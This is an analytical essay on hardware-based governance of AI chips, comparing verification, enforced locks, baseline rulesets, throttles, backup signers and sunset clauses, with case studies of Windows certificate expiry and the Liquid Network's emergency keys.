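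### Why reports might hold up better than locks

Aarne and Petrie lean toward thinking that a verification-based agreement would be more stable than one that puts locks on the chips. If one side cheats on a verification-based agreement, the other side's chips are unrestricted, so it can respond as soon as it detects the violation. The first defector therefore gets only a small lead, and its probability of winning, P(W | D), stays close to 50 percent.

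If chips enforce the rules, a state that bypasses the locks on its own chips can pull ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted. The rival then has to work out how to unlock its own chips, which could take a long time. Suppose the first state to defect would have a 55 percent chance of winning under verification and an 85 percent chance under enforced rules. In the main example, defecting would be worth 0.74 under verification and 1.15 under enforced rules, so a state would have reason to cheat only under enforced rules.

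Expiring rules make this worse. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had bypassed its own locks could refuse to sign any more updates, which would shut down its rivals' chips. If chips kept their last ruleset instead, the rivals would still be bound by the old rules, but their chips would keep working.

A drawback of verification is that it leaves the chips unrestricted, so they are all available for a race the moment an agreement collapses. Aarne and Petrie expect such a race to be very fast and dangerous. In their model, a higher P(doom) discourages defection, so the danger makes the agreement more stable, but it also makes a collapse much worse. They would favor enforced rules if a state could do catastrophic damage, or gain a decisive lead, before others had time to react. With monitoring close to real time, the state might have to do this within hours, which they didn't find plausible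 in April 2025.

The comparison also omits the probability that a state can defect at all. P(W | D) applies to a state that has already managed to defect. With locks on the chips, a state must first find a way past them, and it may never succeed. The model shows that a state able to cheat has less reason to do so under verification, but this would hold even if many more states could cheat under verification than with locks.

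### Rules that can only loosen

Another way to avoid expiry dates is a ratchet, in which chips start out under strict rules that later updates can only relax. Aarne and Petrie observe that nobody needs to program in the restriction, because owners who can decline updates will never install a stricter one. Being able to decline updates also protects owners from future abuse, because no later regulator can make them accept a version that requires their chips to "phone home".

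Aarne and Petrie imagine that governments might adopt such strict starting rules after a major incident that convinces them the risks from advanced AI are real but leaves them unsure how large. New chips might then block every workload above a moderate amount of computation, and the approvers would add exceptions for particular kinds of work over time. The first chips would go to data centers that run approved models. Frontier research, which the incident had paused, would move onto the new chips gradually.

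If the approvers lost their keys or deadlocked, the rules would stay as they were. Owners could still do everything already permitted and would miss out only on future exceptions. Under a ratchet, every change relaxes the rules, so a veto, which leaves the old rules in force, would still favor the most cautious state.

The starting rules can also become too weak. As algorithms improve, developers may be able to build something dangerous with less computation than the original limit, and nobody could lower that limit on chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie reply that governments will face this problem anyway, because they can't control older chips that lack the mechanism.

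### Microsoft's expired certificates

Windows PCs are a deployed example of continuing to run on the last trusted version. They have secure boot too, and for more than a decade they relied on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. Those certificates expired in 2026, two in June and a third in October. One of the June certificates authorized changes to each PC's lists of trusted and banned boot software, so its key did much the same job as a governance key that signs rule updates.

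Microsoft said that a PC without the 2023 replacement certificates would still start and install ordinary Windows updates. It would no longer get security fixes for the software that runs before Windows loads, or new entries on the list of banned programs, so it would become easier to attack as people discovered new flaws. The old boot software still passes the startup check because PC firmware generally doesn't enforce certificate expiry dates. If it did, every PC whose owner missed the change would have failed to start.

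Losing a governance key would be harder to handle than this. Microsoft knew the dates fifteen years ahead, still existed when they arrived, and had replacements ready. PC owners also generally want security fixes, which protect them, whereas the owner of a governed chip might prefer to miss an update that closed a loophole.

### Unpatched flaws and the missing off-switch

Loopholes are a serious problem for chips that never have to update. If someone published a way around a cap on training runs, the owners who most wanted to exceed the cap would be the least likely to install the fix.

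One reply is that other owners could apply pressure to update. A chip can prove which firmware version it runs, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that up-to-date chips could share advanced models only with chips that prove their version is recent enough. Owners would then have to update to get the newest models. That could work well on companies that run other people's models, but it wouldn't restrain a developer that trains its own.

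The objection is also weaker when the key is lost. Nobody can then sign a patch, whether chips fail open or fail closed, and a fail-closed chip avoids running flawed firmware only by shutting down. Forced updates help when a fix exists and the owner refuses to install it, but a designer who wants them has to accept that chips will shut down if the key is lost.

The objection that governments would lose any way to halt chips remotely is harder to answer. Defenders of fail-open can point out that governments have other ways to shut down a data center. Large data centers are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. Officials can cut off the power or order the operator to stop. This physical control may be enough for data centers on a government's own territory.

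Physical control doesn't work on chips that the government can't find or reach. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. American officials can't cut the power to those chips. A verification-based treaty would also have trouble with them, because a hidden chip sends no reports and other states can't retaliate against a violation they haven't noticed.

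Fail-closed licensing wouldn't stop those 450,000 chips either, since they left the factory without it. It could stop chips that smugglers take in future, but the benefit depends on how many still disappear once exporters have to check chips' locations. The Chip Security Act, if it passes, would provide the first real evidence of that.

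## The case for running with reduced capability

Nvidia already sells a product that lets virtual machines share a GPU and slows down any virtual machine without its own license. According to the company's documentation page *Licensing*, a virtual machine that starts up without a license works at full capability for 20 minutes, then drops to an idle level of performance. One that loses contact with the license server slows down when its grace period ends. Full capability returns as soon as the virtual machine gets a valid license.

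An idle chip is not much better than a stopped one, and Nvidia enforces idling in software, which a determined owner could probably get around. A governed chip could fall back to a more useful state. Ideally, if a regulator lost its key, a hospital could keep using AI but a frontier developer could not start a large training run. Whether a design can achieve both depends on what it lets the chip keep doing.

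### A minimum that nobody can revoke

Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline ruleset that would take effect when a chip's operating license runs out and no new one arrives, or when its ruleset expires before the owner installs another. The chip would then allow only a fixed set of computations, and no signature could withdraw them.

Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a "bill of rights" because it limits what the signer can take away. A company that is refused a license loses only the capability above the minimum, not everything its chips can do. Aarne and Petrie add that nobody could use the rules to censor small AI models everywhere, since chips would always allow small enough computations.

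Smugglers would get the same protection. Someone with 5,000 stolen chips and no license could use them for anything the baseline permits, so the chips would still be worth stealing. Withholding licenses from missing chips would also reassure other governments less, because they would know only that the chips were restricted, not that they were idle.

### Letting small groups of chips do anything

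One way to define the minimum is by size. Frontier developers typically train on very large numbers of chips, such as the 100,000-plus H100s that O'Gara and colleagues give as an example. A few dozen chips can do much less. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a small enough cluster, with little bandwidth to the outside, could be allowed to run any computation. They would set the size to roughly match what malicious actors could get anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer graphics chips.

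The chips need a way to check how they are connected, because an owner could lie about it. Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol based on encryption:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which.
2. The guarantee processor on each device works out from this map which devices it will send to.
3. It obtains those devices' public keys, either from an outside governance system that has to approve the connections or from a table stored on the device.
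4. It generates a random session key and uses it to encrypt outgoing data.
5. It sends the session key to the approved devices, in a form that only they can decrypt.

An owner can still plug in an extra device, but it can't read the traffic. The stored table is the only workable option for a fallback in the third step, because chips that needed approval from a governance system would depend on an institution that might no longer exist.

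If the limit applied only to each chip's direct connections, an owner could chain thousands together, because each chip could exchange data with 63 others, and each of those with a different 63. The limit has to cover the group as a whole, including the data that leaves it. Some data must still get through, because a useful cluster has to receive questions and send back answers.

Nobody knows what the bandwidth limit should be. Ansari reports a proposal, prompted by a US Commerce Department request for comment, to hold communication outside an authorized group of chips below 1 gigabyte a second, far less than the 900 gigabytes a second that an H100's fastest links can carry. But a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, so a group could send out a copy in 20 seconds. A model ten times as large would take a little over three minutes. Developers can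 also train one model across several groups that work mostly independently and occasionally combine their results. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents over ordinary internet connections.

A hospital would probably do well under a size limit, because its prompts and answers are small, and it would lose nothing if its model fit on the permitted number of chips. A climate simulation would also run normally if it fit in one group, but a larger one would not, because it divides the atmosphere among many chips that constantly exchange results with their neighbors. A frontier training run would have to be split among separate groups, and how much that slowed it would depend on how good the methods for training this way become. The limit might therefore harm a large climate simulation more than a frontier training run.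 According to Ansari, nobody has published an analysis of which bandwidth threshold would block frontier training but spare legitimate supercomputing.

Cheating could also be easy. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could relay averaged training updates between groups. An attacker would then have to break only those few devices, whereas defeating a license requirement means breaking every chip.

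### Approving particular jobs for good

The other way to define the minimum is by workload. Authorities could sign a specific job as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards, and the chip would accept that signature forever. Petrie and colleagues would allow a signed job even on a cluster too large to run arbitrary code, and would extend the idea to common scientific simulations. These approvals would remain valid if the private signing key were lost, because a chip needs only the public key to check a signature.

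A hospital that used an approved model could keep running it at full speed on as many chips as it liked. But while the key was unavailable, it couldn't move to a newer model or fix a fault in the old one's safeguards, because either change would need a new signature. The climate simulation is a harder case because researchers often alter their code, and a signature on last month's version doesn't cover this month's. A weather agency could keep running the same program every day, but a university group testing a new model of cloud formation might not be able to run it. The frontier training run would be blocked, since nobody would have approved it.

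This approach gives the tightest control of research, but it requires a lot of work in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a stricter version, in which a verifier approves every workload and chips run only with a valid signature. It rates the feasibility as medium, at two to five years, and warns that the verifier may need substantial access to a developer's algorithms. A list of permanent approvals would be shorter, but someone would still have to inspect each entry, and more carefully, because they couldn't revoke an approval later.

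Petrie and colleagues warn that individual states could undermine international rules if they could approve their own workloads. A state that expected a deadlock could sign its next training run as safe and keep training. Requiring several states to sign each approval would prevent this, but the list of approved workloads would then be more likely to be out of date when an outage began.

### Slowing the chip down

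A throttle is much simpler because the chip doesn't have to detect what it is computing or what it is connected to. Petrie and Aarne describe a minimal, irrevocable version of the rules that partly throttles the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between limiting everything a chip does and limiting one capability, such as memory transfers.

If a chip limited only its connections to other chips, small jobs would run at nearly full speed. A hospital whose model fitted on one chip would hardly notice, but a hospital whose model was spread over eight chips might find the model unusable. A large climate simulation would run much more slowly.

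An overall slowdown affects all three users in the same proportion, but a more selective throttle may be possible. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100, restricted different parts of its memory system, and measured the effect on each stage of running a language model: reading the prompt, and generating the answer one piece at a time. When they cut the chip's shared cache (a store of fast memory) to an eighth of its size, prompt reading slowed by 80 percent and answer generation by only 3 percent. When they made the cache respond eight times more slowly, the pattern reversed, and answer generation slowed more than prompt reading.

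Ma and Forzani also ran six other programs, from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion, which slowed far less than the language models did. The exception was a program that updates each point of a grid from its neighbors, as many climate codes do, and it slowed substantially only when they restricted a different kind of memory. Disabling some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

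So a climate simulation might keep most of its speed under a well-chosen throttle. The hospital is worse off, because its service is a language model, which is what Ma and Forzani designed their throttle to slow. Shrinking the cache might avoid this. Like prompt reading, training multiplies large blocks of numbers and reuses the same data many times, so a smaller cache could slow training a lot while barely slowing answers. But Ma and Forzani only tested running models, not training them, and did so in simulation. They also designed the throttle to respond to a warning about a dangerous AI system, so to serve as a fallback it would have to turn on when a license expired.

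### Choosing how much to leave

Running a chip with reduced capability requires choosing the minimum capability it will keep. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous minimum leaves the regulator little control, while a very low one is almost the same as having no minimum. It is hard to find a level in between.

Suppose a hospital owns 50 H100s and a developer owns 100,000, and every unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal speed, as in the RAND scheme. An H100 can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, the developer's time to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is

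10<sup>25</sup> / (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>) seconds, or about 145 days.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk. The table shows what other throttles would do.

| Speed each chip keeps | Hospital's 50 chips are worth | Developer's 100,000 chips are worth | Developer reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations in |
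|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 chips | 100,000 chips | 1.4 days |
| 10% | 5 chips | 10,000 chips | 14 days |
| 1% | half a chip | 1,000 chips | 145 days |
| 0.1% | a twentieth of a chip | 100 chips | 4 years |

At 1 percent of normal capacity, the hospital's service would effectively shut down, but the developer could still train a model that European law treats as a systemic risk in under five months. A larger run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about four years, so this limit would seriously hinder frontier training. At 10 percent, the hospital could keep its most urgent services going, but the developer would finish the larger run in about 145 days.

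No percentage solves this, because the developer always keeps 2,000 times as much computing power as the hospital. The chip can't adjust its limit to the size of the owner's fleet, since it can't detect how many other chips the owner has. An owner who saw an outage coming could also buy more chips. With a million chips, the developer would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in two weeks even at 1 percent.

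A size limit separates the hospital from the developer much better than a throttle does. If groups of up to 64 chips could run anything, the hospital would keep all its capability. The developer's chips would also run at full speed, but in more than 1,500 separate groups, and one group would need about six years to complete 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer could still use its whole fleet to run existing models for customers. The size limit loses its advantage over a throttle if the groups can train together effectively over their remaining bandwidth.

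### Flaws that nobody can reliably fix

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would struggle to make owners update a baseline ruleset, so its bugs and loopholes might be permanent. These are more serious than ordinary bugs because an owner can switch to the baseline ruleset on purpose by letting their license lapse. If someone found a way to make the chips miscount the size of a cluster, any owner who wanted to escape the rules could stop renewing and use it, so the licensing scheme would restrain owners no better than the baseline ruleset did.

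Licenses that require a minimum firmware version would partly fix a flawed baseline, because only owners who could manage without a license would keep the old version. But a regulator could also use this requirement to narrow the baseline, and owners would have to accept the change to get their next license. This weakens the baseline's claim to be a bill of rights.

A simple fallback is less likely to contain a permanent mistake. A fixed throttle has little logic to get wrong, whereas a size limit depends on encryption, device identities and traffic measurements, and a list of approved jobs depends on the chip identifying each job correctly. The designs that work best for the hospital are therefore the most likely to contain such a mistake.

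A fallback can also become too permissive without any bug. Petrie and colleagues point out that a model's full danger may not be clear until long after its release. If someone learned to get past an approved model's safeguards, the authorities couldn't stop unlicensed chips from running it. Size limits and throttles, like the fixed limit in a ratchet, would also become less restrictive as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, after five years the throttled developer could do in less than five days what takes 145 days now. A designer could make the limit shrink on a fixed schedule, but would have to guess the rate of progress years ahead, and honest owners would lose capability every year that an outage continued.

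Older chips complicate the choice of limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that chips without any governance mechanism will make up a significant share of the world's computing power during a long transition period. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in mechanisms would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to replace the older ones in frontier development, from when a manufacturer starts work. During those years a generous baseline would do little harm, because anyone restrained by a stricter one could look for older chips instead. Once the older chips were gone, regulators might want a stricter baseline, but by then many chips would permanently carry the generous one.

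### What early chips could manage

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a baseline ruleset could perhaps be added later, since it would be hard to build at first. A size limit needs encrypted links between chips. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the H100 has dedicated hardware to encrypt its connection to the rest of the server, but its faster chip-to-chip links would probably need additional hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on those links would take computation equal to about 3 percent of the chip's capacity, which seems acceptable. The rest of the system is further from being ready. Ansari rates networking limits built into chips as "speculative", the lowest feasibility rating.

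Repairs also pose a problem. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace broken ones securely as an open question, particularly for designs that fix a group's permitted members in advance. If adding a new member required an official signature, a group would shrink each time one of its chips failed while the key was unavailable.

Monthly updates could fix early bugs in the ordinary rules, but a permanent fallback would have to be right from the start. The best fallback for the first generation of governed chips might therefore be a throttle, and a throttle strict enough to slow a frontier developer would leave the hospital with almost no computing power.

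### Separate defaults for research and deployment

Aarne and Petrie argue that if a baseline worked, states would be more willing to accept majority voting on new rules, since an outvoted state could decline the update and run its chips at the baseline. A baseline that allowed most uses other than research might also make lifetime extensions unnecessary. But major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. A state might tolerate a few months of exclusion while someone replaced a lost key. If it expected the exclusion to last for years, it would have good reason to keep a reserve of ungoverned chips or to work on breaking the locks.

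A baseline could do more for owners who just run finished systems if only research chips depended on current signatures, as in Aarne and Petrie's narrower version of the veto. Petrie and colleagues describe how, in everyday conditions, most deployment chips could run without a license from the start if authorities had approved the most popular models. Owners would apply for a license only when they wanted to develop something new. The hospital might not notice a lost key until it wanted to change its model. Regulators would also issue fewer licenses.

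This is probably the best use of a baseline, because it keeps most owners out of the dispute. It works better if it combines both kinds of permission. The hospital could run an approved model on any number of chips and try an unapproved one on a small group of chips, and a university could do the same with its simulations. Only large, unapproved jobs would depend on the governance key.

However, research and deployment overlap. Ansari describes ways around limits on training, including distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and using more computation when running a model. A developer could have an approved model produce training data or write research code on thousands of unlicensed deployment chips. The developer would then need a license only for the final training run, and perhaps not even for that if small groups of chips were enough. Tighter restrictions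 on the use of approved models wouldn't help much, since a chip can't detect why someone requested a piece of code.

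## The case for backup signers and time limits

The main argument for backup signers is that a person can often find out why a license hasn't arrived, while a chip can't. If a regulator stops responding, officials elsewhere can telephone, read the news or send someone to the building. They may learn within days whether a fire destroyed the key or the regulator is withholding its signature on purpose. The power to sign would therefore pass to a backup able to judge the cause, and the chip would resort to its default only if the backup didn't respond either.

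Time limits can also provide options between stopping a chip and letting it run. A deadlocked group could extend the old rules while it negotiates, or a chip's restrictions could end permanently after some years.

### Extending the old rules during a deadlock

Under Aarne and Petrie's treaty design, new rules need every approver's signature, but a majority can extend the old ones. Suppose there are three approvers, A, B and C, and version 4 of the rules lasts three months, from January 1 to March 31. A failed negotiation might go like this:

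- **January:** New evidence suggests that smaller training runs than expected can be dangerous. A drafts version 5, which lowers the cap on training runs.
- **February:** B agrees. C objects that the lower cap would hurt its developers most, and refuses to sign.
- **March:** The talks stall. Without an extension, every governed chip would lock down at the end of the month. In the middle of March, A and B extend version 4 to June 30, which gives owners two weeks to install the extension.
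- **April to June:** Chips run under the old cap while the talks continue.
- **July:** Either C has accepted a compromise and version 5 is in force, or A and B have extended version 4 again.

C's refusal doesn't stop the chips, because two signatures are enough for an extension. But C has kept the old cap, which is what it wanted. A and B could pressure C by refusing to extend, but that would stop their own chips too.

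Now suppose that C supports version 5 but loses its key in a fire in February. A and B can keep the chips running for years by extending version 4, but any new firmware version needs all three signatures, even if it only fixes a security hole. Chips would also need a firmware update before they accepted a new key for C, and C can't sign that update, so the approvers can't replace the lost key.

The three approvers could prepare for this by agreeing in advance that any two of them may replace the third's key. This would be possible because Petrie and Aarne would allow different types of update to need different signers, and an update could change the rules for accepting later ones. The danger is that A and B could then remove C merely for disagreeing with them, even if C still had its key.

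### Signing two versions at once

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a single approver extend the rules. This would give the best protection against deadlock but make cheating easy. Suppose all three approvers sign version 5, with its lower cap. B could then secretly sign an extension of version 4 and install it in a hidden data center, where chips would keep training under the higher cap because they can't tell that version 5 exists.

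One remedy is to require more signatures for an extension. If it takes *e* of *n* approvers, then *e* of them can secretly keep the old rules in force, and *n* − *e* + 1 can block an honest extension. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising the threshold makes secret extensions harder but blocking easier. Either takes two approvers when the threshold is two of three, and four when it is four of seven. A larger group is safer against both, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be slower to agree on new rules.

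Chips could also prove remotely which version they are running. Rollback protection would stop an owner from installing version 5, proving that it was installed, and then going back to version 4. But B could hide some chips and claim that they couldn't report because they were missing.

The most ambitious remedy puts each approver's private key inside a separate guarantee processor. The processor would number or time-stamp everything it signed and keep a record, so it could refuse to sign two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Serial numbers might also expose a secret extension that B had signed before version 5. If B's last public signature was number 11 and its signature on version 5 was number 13, the other approvers would ask what number 12 was.

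However, this conflicts with the standard advice to keep backups. Anyone with a copy of the key outside the device could sign without leaving a record. If the device held the only copy, a fire could destroy the key. Several devices could each hold a copy and share one record, but a device that lost contact with the others would have to stop signing, since its record might be missing their latest signatures.

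### A license from any one of several states

Double-signing is cheating only if a single approver isn't supposed to keep chips running alone. Under Aarne and Petrie's alternative for operating licenses, any one of several states may openly keep the chips running by itself.

This makes an accidental shutdown very unlikely. Suppose three states issue licenses, and each is unable or unwilling to sign 2 percent of the time, independently of the others. The table compares three rules for how many of them must sign.

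| Licenses a chip needs | Time each year when it can't get them | Keys a thief needs | States that must refuse to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 4 minutes | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 10 hours | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 21 days | 3 | 1 |

The 2 percent figure is an illustration, and real outages wouldn't be independent. A war could involve all three states, and a bug in shared software could stop all three from signing at once.

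The off-switch would still work on chips that no issuing state wanted to run, such as those held by a criminal gang, but not on chips that an issuing state had smuggled for its own program, because that state could license them itself. Limiting each state's licenses to chips on its own territory would stop one dissenting government from keeping chips running worldwide, but every chip would then depend on a single government again.

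The rules could also weaken. If each license specifies the oldest firmware version it works with, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, a lenient state could specify an outdated one. Owners who had never installed the stricter version could then keep using their chips under the old rules. Letting any one of several states issue licenses therefore suits governments that worry more about being cut off than about each other's recklessness.

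### How the Liquid Network's emergency keys work

No governed chip has a backup signer, but the Liquid Network, a financial network, has had one for years. The company Blockstream built Liquid and launched it in 2018 as a separate ledger for trading tokens that each represent one bitcoin. Users get tokens by sending bitcoin to a shared wallet. According to Blockstream's *How does the Liquid Federation's multisig work?*, fifteen companies, known as functionaries, each hold one key to this wallet in a hardware security module, and eleven must sign before any bitcoin can leave.

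If five functionaries lost their keys, the other ten couldn't move the money. The keys could be lost through excessive caution as well as carelessness. *Strong Federations* (Dilley, Poelstra and colleagues, 2016), the paper that set out Liquid's design, explains that a module deletes its keys if it detects a compromise, which freezes the network on purpose. Liquid therefore has three emergency keys, which Blockstream keeps offline in different parts of the world. Any two of them can move the bitcoin, but only after a period of inactivity.

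Each sum in the wallet has a timelock, a condition enforced by Bitcoin itself, and the emergency keys can't be used to spend the money until the timelock expires. As long as the functionaries are working, they regularly send the money back to their own wallet, which starts a new timelock. If they stop, the timelocks expire and the emergency keys become usable without anyone having to declare an emergency. The timelocks are measured in blocks added to Bitcoin's public ledger, roughly one every ten minutes.

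Published accounts give the waiting period as 7, 14, 28 or 30 days, largely because they measure different things. Blockstream explains that a new deposit gets a timelock of 4,032 blocks, or 28 days, while change returned to the wallet after a withdrawal gets 14 days. The functionaries renew any timelock that has gone 7 days without a refresh, so one that started at 14 days can have only 7 left. If the network stopped at that moment, the emergency keys could start moving some of the money after 7 days and all of it after 28.

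The 14 days is also the minimum wait that Blockstream originally intended, before a patch in 2020 shortened it. The 30 days comes from older documentation, quoted by CoinDesk (2020), and may be 28 rounded up. Liquid Network's *Technical Overview*, the current documentation, describes the wait only as "an extended period". Liquid Network's *Expanding Transparency* reports that an upgrade called DynaFed is now active. The upgrade lets the federation lengthen the timelocks or disable the emergency keys, so the numbers may have changed.

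### The 2020 fault

On June 25, 2020, the timelock on 870 bitcoin expired while the Liquid network was running normally. The money, then worth about $8 million, had been waiting since June 11, which fits a 14-day timelock. James Prestwich, the developer who noticed, told CoinDesk that for about an hour the emergency keys could have moved it. *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue*, a Blockstream blog post (Back, 2020), puts the exposure at 40 minutes and adds that nobody had ever used the keys.

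The functionaries' servers and their security modules had different timelock settings, so the network sometimes renewed a timelock shortly after it expired. Blockstream already knew about the problem, but fully fixing it required updating the modules, which for security reasons meant physical access to each device. Back explains that the company had put this off when little money was at stake, and that pandemic lockdowns then made it almost impossible. Blockstream eventually patched the servers, and four functionaries had the new software by July 3. The patch made the network renew timelocks earlier, but it also cut the minimum wait before the emergency keys could act from 14 days to 7.

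Prestwich called the emergency keys an "administrator backdoor". For most of an hour, the safety of the 870 bitcoin depended on one company rather than eleven of fifteen. A wrong setting could likewise give a chip regulator's backup signers their power too early, even if no one had lost a key. A backup with fewer custodians than the regular scheme would be easier to assemble in an emergency, but its custodians would also be easier to bribe or rob.

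### Did the September 2026 pause bring the emergency keys close to use?

Liquid has stopped at least twice with its keys intact. On October 4, 2021, mismatched settings in an upgrade stopped the functionaries from signing new blocks, according to Liquid Network's *Liquid Hard Fork Diagnostic Report*. Developers delivered a patch within hours, but each operator had to install it. CoinDesk (2021) reported that ten of the fifteen had done so by the next day, one short of the eleven needed. The oversight board expected the network to be running again within another 24 hours, well inside the seven-day minimum.

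The 2026 incident was much more serious. On September 6, someone used a software bug to create about 4,000 tokens with no bitcoin behind them and exchanged them for 3,996 real bitcoin. Narula (2026) explains that the functionaries were working as intended, apart from the bug, and that nobody had stolen a signing key. The network stopped the next day. Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack* records the last block at 04:49 UTC on September 7 and no new one by midday on September 9. According to a news report carried by LCX, Liquid announced on September 10 that the functionaries were signing blocks again, but without transactions.

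Block signing therefore stopped for about three days, less than half the minimum wait. But the functionaries renew timelocks by signing Bitcoin transactions, which is a separate job from signing Liquid's own blocks, so renewals may have stopped for longer. Withdrawals were still suspended on September 18. If the functionaries had also stopped renewing timelocks, the emergency keys could have moved some of the older money from about September 14.

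Neither Bitquery nor Narula reports that any timelock expired. The wallet held about 3,601 bitcoin on September 9, and the timelock on 3,400 of that had started only two days earlier, when the hacker returned it. With a timelock of at least 14 days, the emergency keys could not have moved that sum before September 21, even if nobody had renewed the timelock. So the keys probably never came close to controlling most of the wallet.

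Backup signers couldn't have prevented the loss anyway, because the original signers were still responding and eleven of them approved a withdrawal they should have refused. Sawinyh (2026) writes in *Liquid Network* that "fifteen honest signers will unanimously sign the same mistake" if they all run the same faulty code. A backup that checked license applications with the regulator's own software would repeat the regulator's errors.

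### Giving a chip a backup signer

A governed chip could store backup public keys and accept their signatures only if its last regular authorization is older than a certain age. Petrie and Aarne's requirements permit this because they allow an update's acceptance to depend on conditions other than who signed it.

The waiting period would have to end well before the chips stopped. Suppose each authorization lasts 90 days and the regular signers renew it every 30. If a renewal doesn't arrive, the chips can run for another 60 days. If the backup keys become valid 28 days after the missed renewal, the backups have 32 days to investigate, sign and deliver a new authorization. But a deliberate halt would then take two to three months. Dividing all these periods by ten would shorten that to at most nine days, but it would also leave the backups about three days to respond.

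An owner could unplug a chip's network cable to make its regulator appear unavailable. With a timed backup, this gains the owner nothing, because a person still has to sign. A smuggler who kept 5,000 chips offline for 28 days would have chips ready to accept a backup signature, but would still have to ask a backup signer for one.

The time limit would also run during a deliberate halt. If regulators stopped signing because of a dangerous discovery, the backup keys would become valid just as they would after a fire, so regulators would have to trust the backup signers to decide whether the halt continued. One way to limit the backup signers' power is to let them extend existing licenses but not issue new ones or change the rules. Another is to delay the effect of their signatures. Liquid similarly delays changes to its list of approved withdrawal addresses by three days to leave time to detect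 an attacker.

The backup signer should also give up its power once the regular signers are working again. *Emergency Consensus Mode*, from the documentation of another blockchain, VIZ, describes a backup signer that takes over after the network has stalled for one hour and steps aside once the regular signers have produced 21 blocks in a row. The one-hour limit works for VIZ because its signers are supposed to produce blocks continuously, so an hour without any means that something is wrong. An hour would be far too short for a regulator that signs a few files each month.

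A backup signer doesn't help if it fails along with the regular signers. A second office of the same agency would still be able to sign after a fire at the first, but not if the legislature abolished the agency. A foreign regulator or an international body would be more independent, but it would need legal authority to sign, and some governments would object to giving it a key.

### Restrictions that end by themselves

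If the backups disappeared too, a sunset clause would be the last resort. The chip would release itself from its restrictions without anyone's signature.

The simplest time limit is a fixed end date, for example five years after manufacture. It would work even if every key had been lost, and it would assure importing countries that they would eventually have full control of the hardware. But the restrictions would also end on schedule if the regulator was still operating and thought them necessary. Lawmakers would normally deal with this by allowing renewal, but a chip would have to receive the renewal as a message, and the owner would block it to let the restrictions expire.

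The regulator could get around this by attaching the renewal to something the owner needs. If each operating license moved the end date to five years after the license was signed, an owner who kept using the chip would keep accepting later dates. The restrictions would then end only after five years without a new license. This would free an honest owner whose regulator had vanished, but also a smuggler who had kept the chips in a warehouse for that long.

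The restrictions could instead end when the chip is obsolete, so that there would be little to gain by waiting. But a chip can't detect when it is obsolete. An official could announce it in a signed message, which owners would gladly install, but nobody could sign that message after the key was lost. The designer would have to forecast how fast new chips will improve and set the date in advance, which is again a fixed end date.

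### What a five-year-old chip is worth

The temptation to wait would depend on how fast chips lose their value. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI which suggests that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. Estimating a chip's value from this also requires an assumption about how far behind it has fallen when developers stop using it at the frontier. If it then does a quarter as much work as a new chip, the relative value of a chip bought just as its successor came out would halve every 1.35 to 1.95 years. After five years, it would be worth between 8 and 17 percent of a new one. The table shows how much these estimates change with the assumption.

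| Work an old chip does, relative to a new one, when it leaves frontier use | Value after five years if that takes 2.7 years | Value after five years if it takes 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 28% | 41% |
| A quarter | 8% | 17% |
| A tenth | 1% | 5% |

The upper rows may be closer to the truth. Old generations drop out partly because companies buy more chips every year, not only because each new chip is faster. Petrie and Aarne add that old chips would stay useful for longer if the world's stock of computing power grew more slowly.

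At 8 to 17 percent, a smuggler who held 5,000 chips for five years would have the equivalent of roughly 400 to 850 new ones. Few criminals would tie up their money for that long, but a government might. If the 450,000 chips that smugglers reportedly took into China in 2024 and 2025 had carried a five-year sunset clause, they would be equivalent to 35,000 to 76,000 new chips when it took effect, still enough for a large supercomputer.

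Comparing an old chip with a new one makes sense if the worry is that a rival might catch up, but not if the worry is a danger that takes a fixed amount of skill, such as designing a bioweapon. The old chip is as fast as ever, and algorithms will have improved. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, then after five years 5,000 chips could do what would have taken 160,000 when they were locked. Regulators with this worry would want a much longer sunset period, or no sunset at all.

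The same figures are a reason not to rely on a sunset clause in an outage. An honest owner who waited out five years of silence would also get back hardware worth 8 to 17 percent of a new chip. A waiting period long enough to deter smugglers would be too long to save a business. A fixed date works better for owners of older chips, since a company whose regulator lost its key in the fourth year would wait only one more year. But a sunset clause is mainly useful for ensuring that the restrictions don't outlive their purpose, and something else has to keep chips running until it takes effect.

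Counting licensed work instead of years would remove the reward for waiting. With the example license from Petrie's 2024 design, five years of continuous use takes about 315 licenses, so a chip could stop requiring licenses after using that many. A chip in a smuggler's warehouse would never reach that count, but neither would an honest owner's chip if the key was lost before then.

### A clock that the owner can't change

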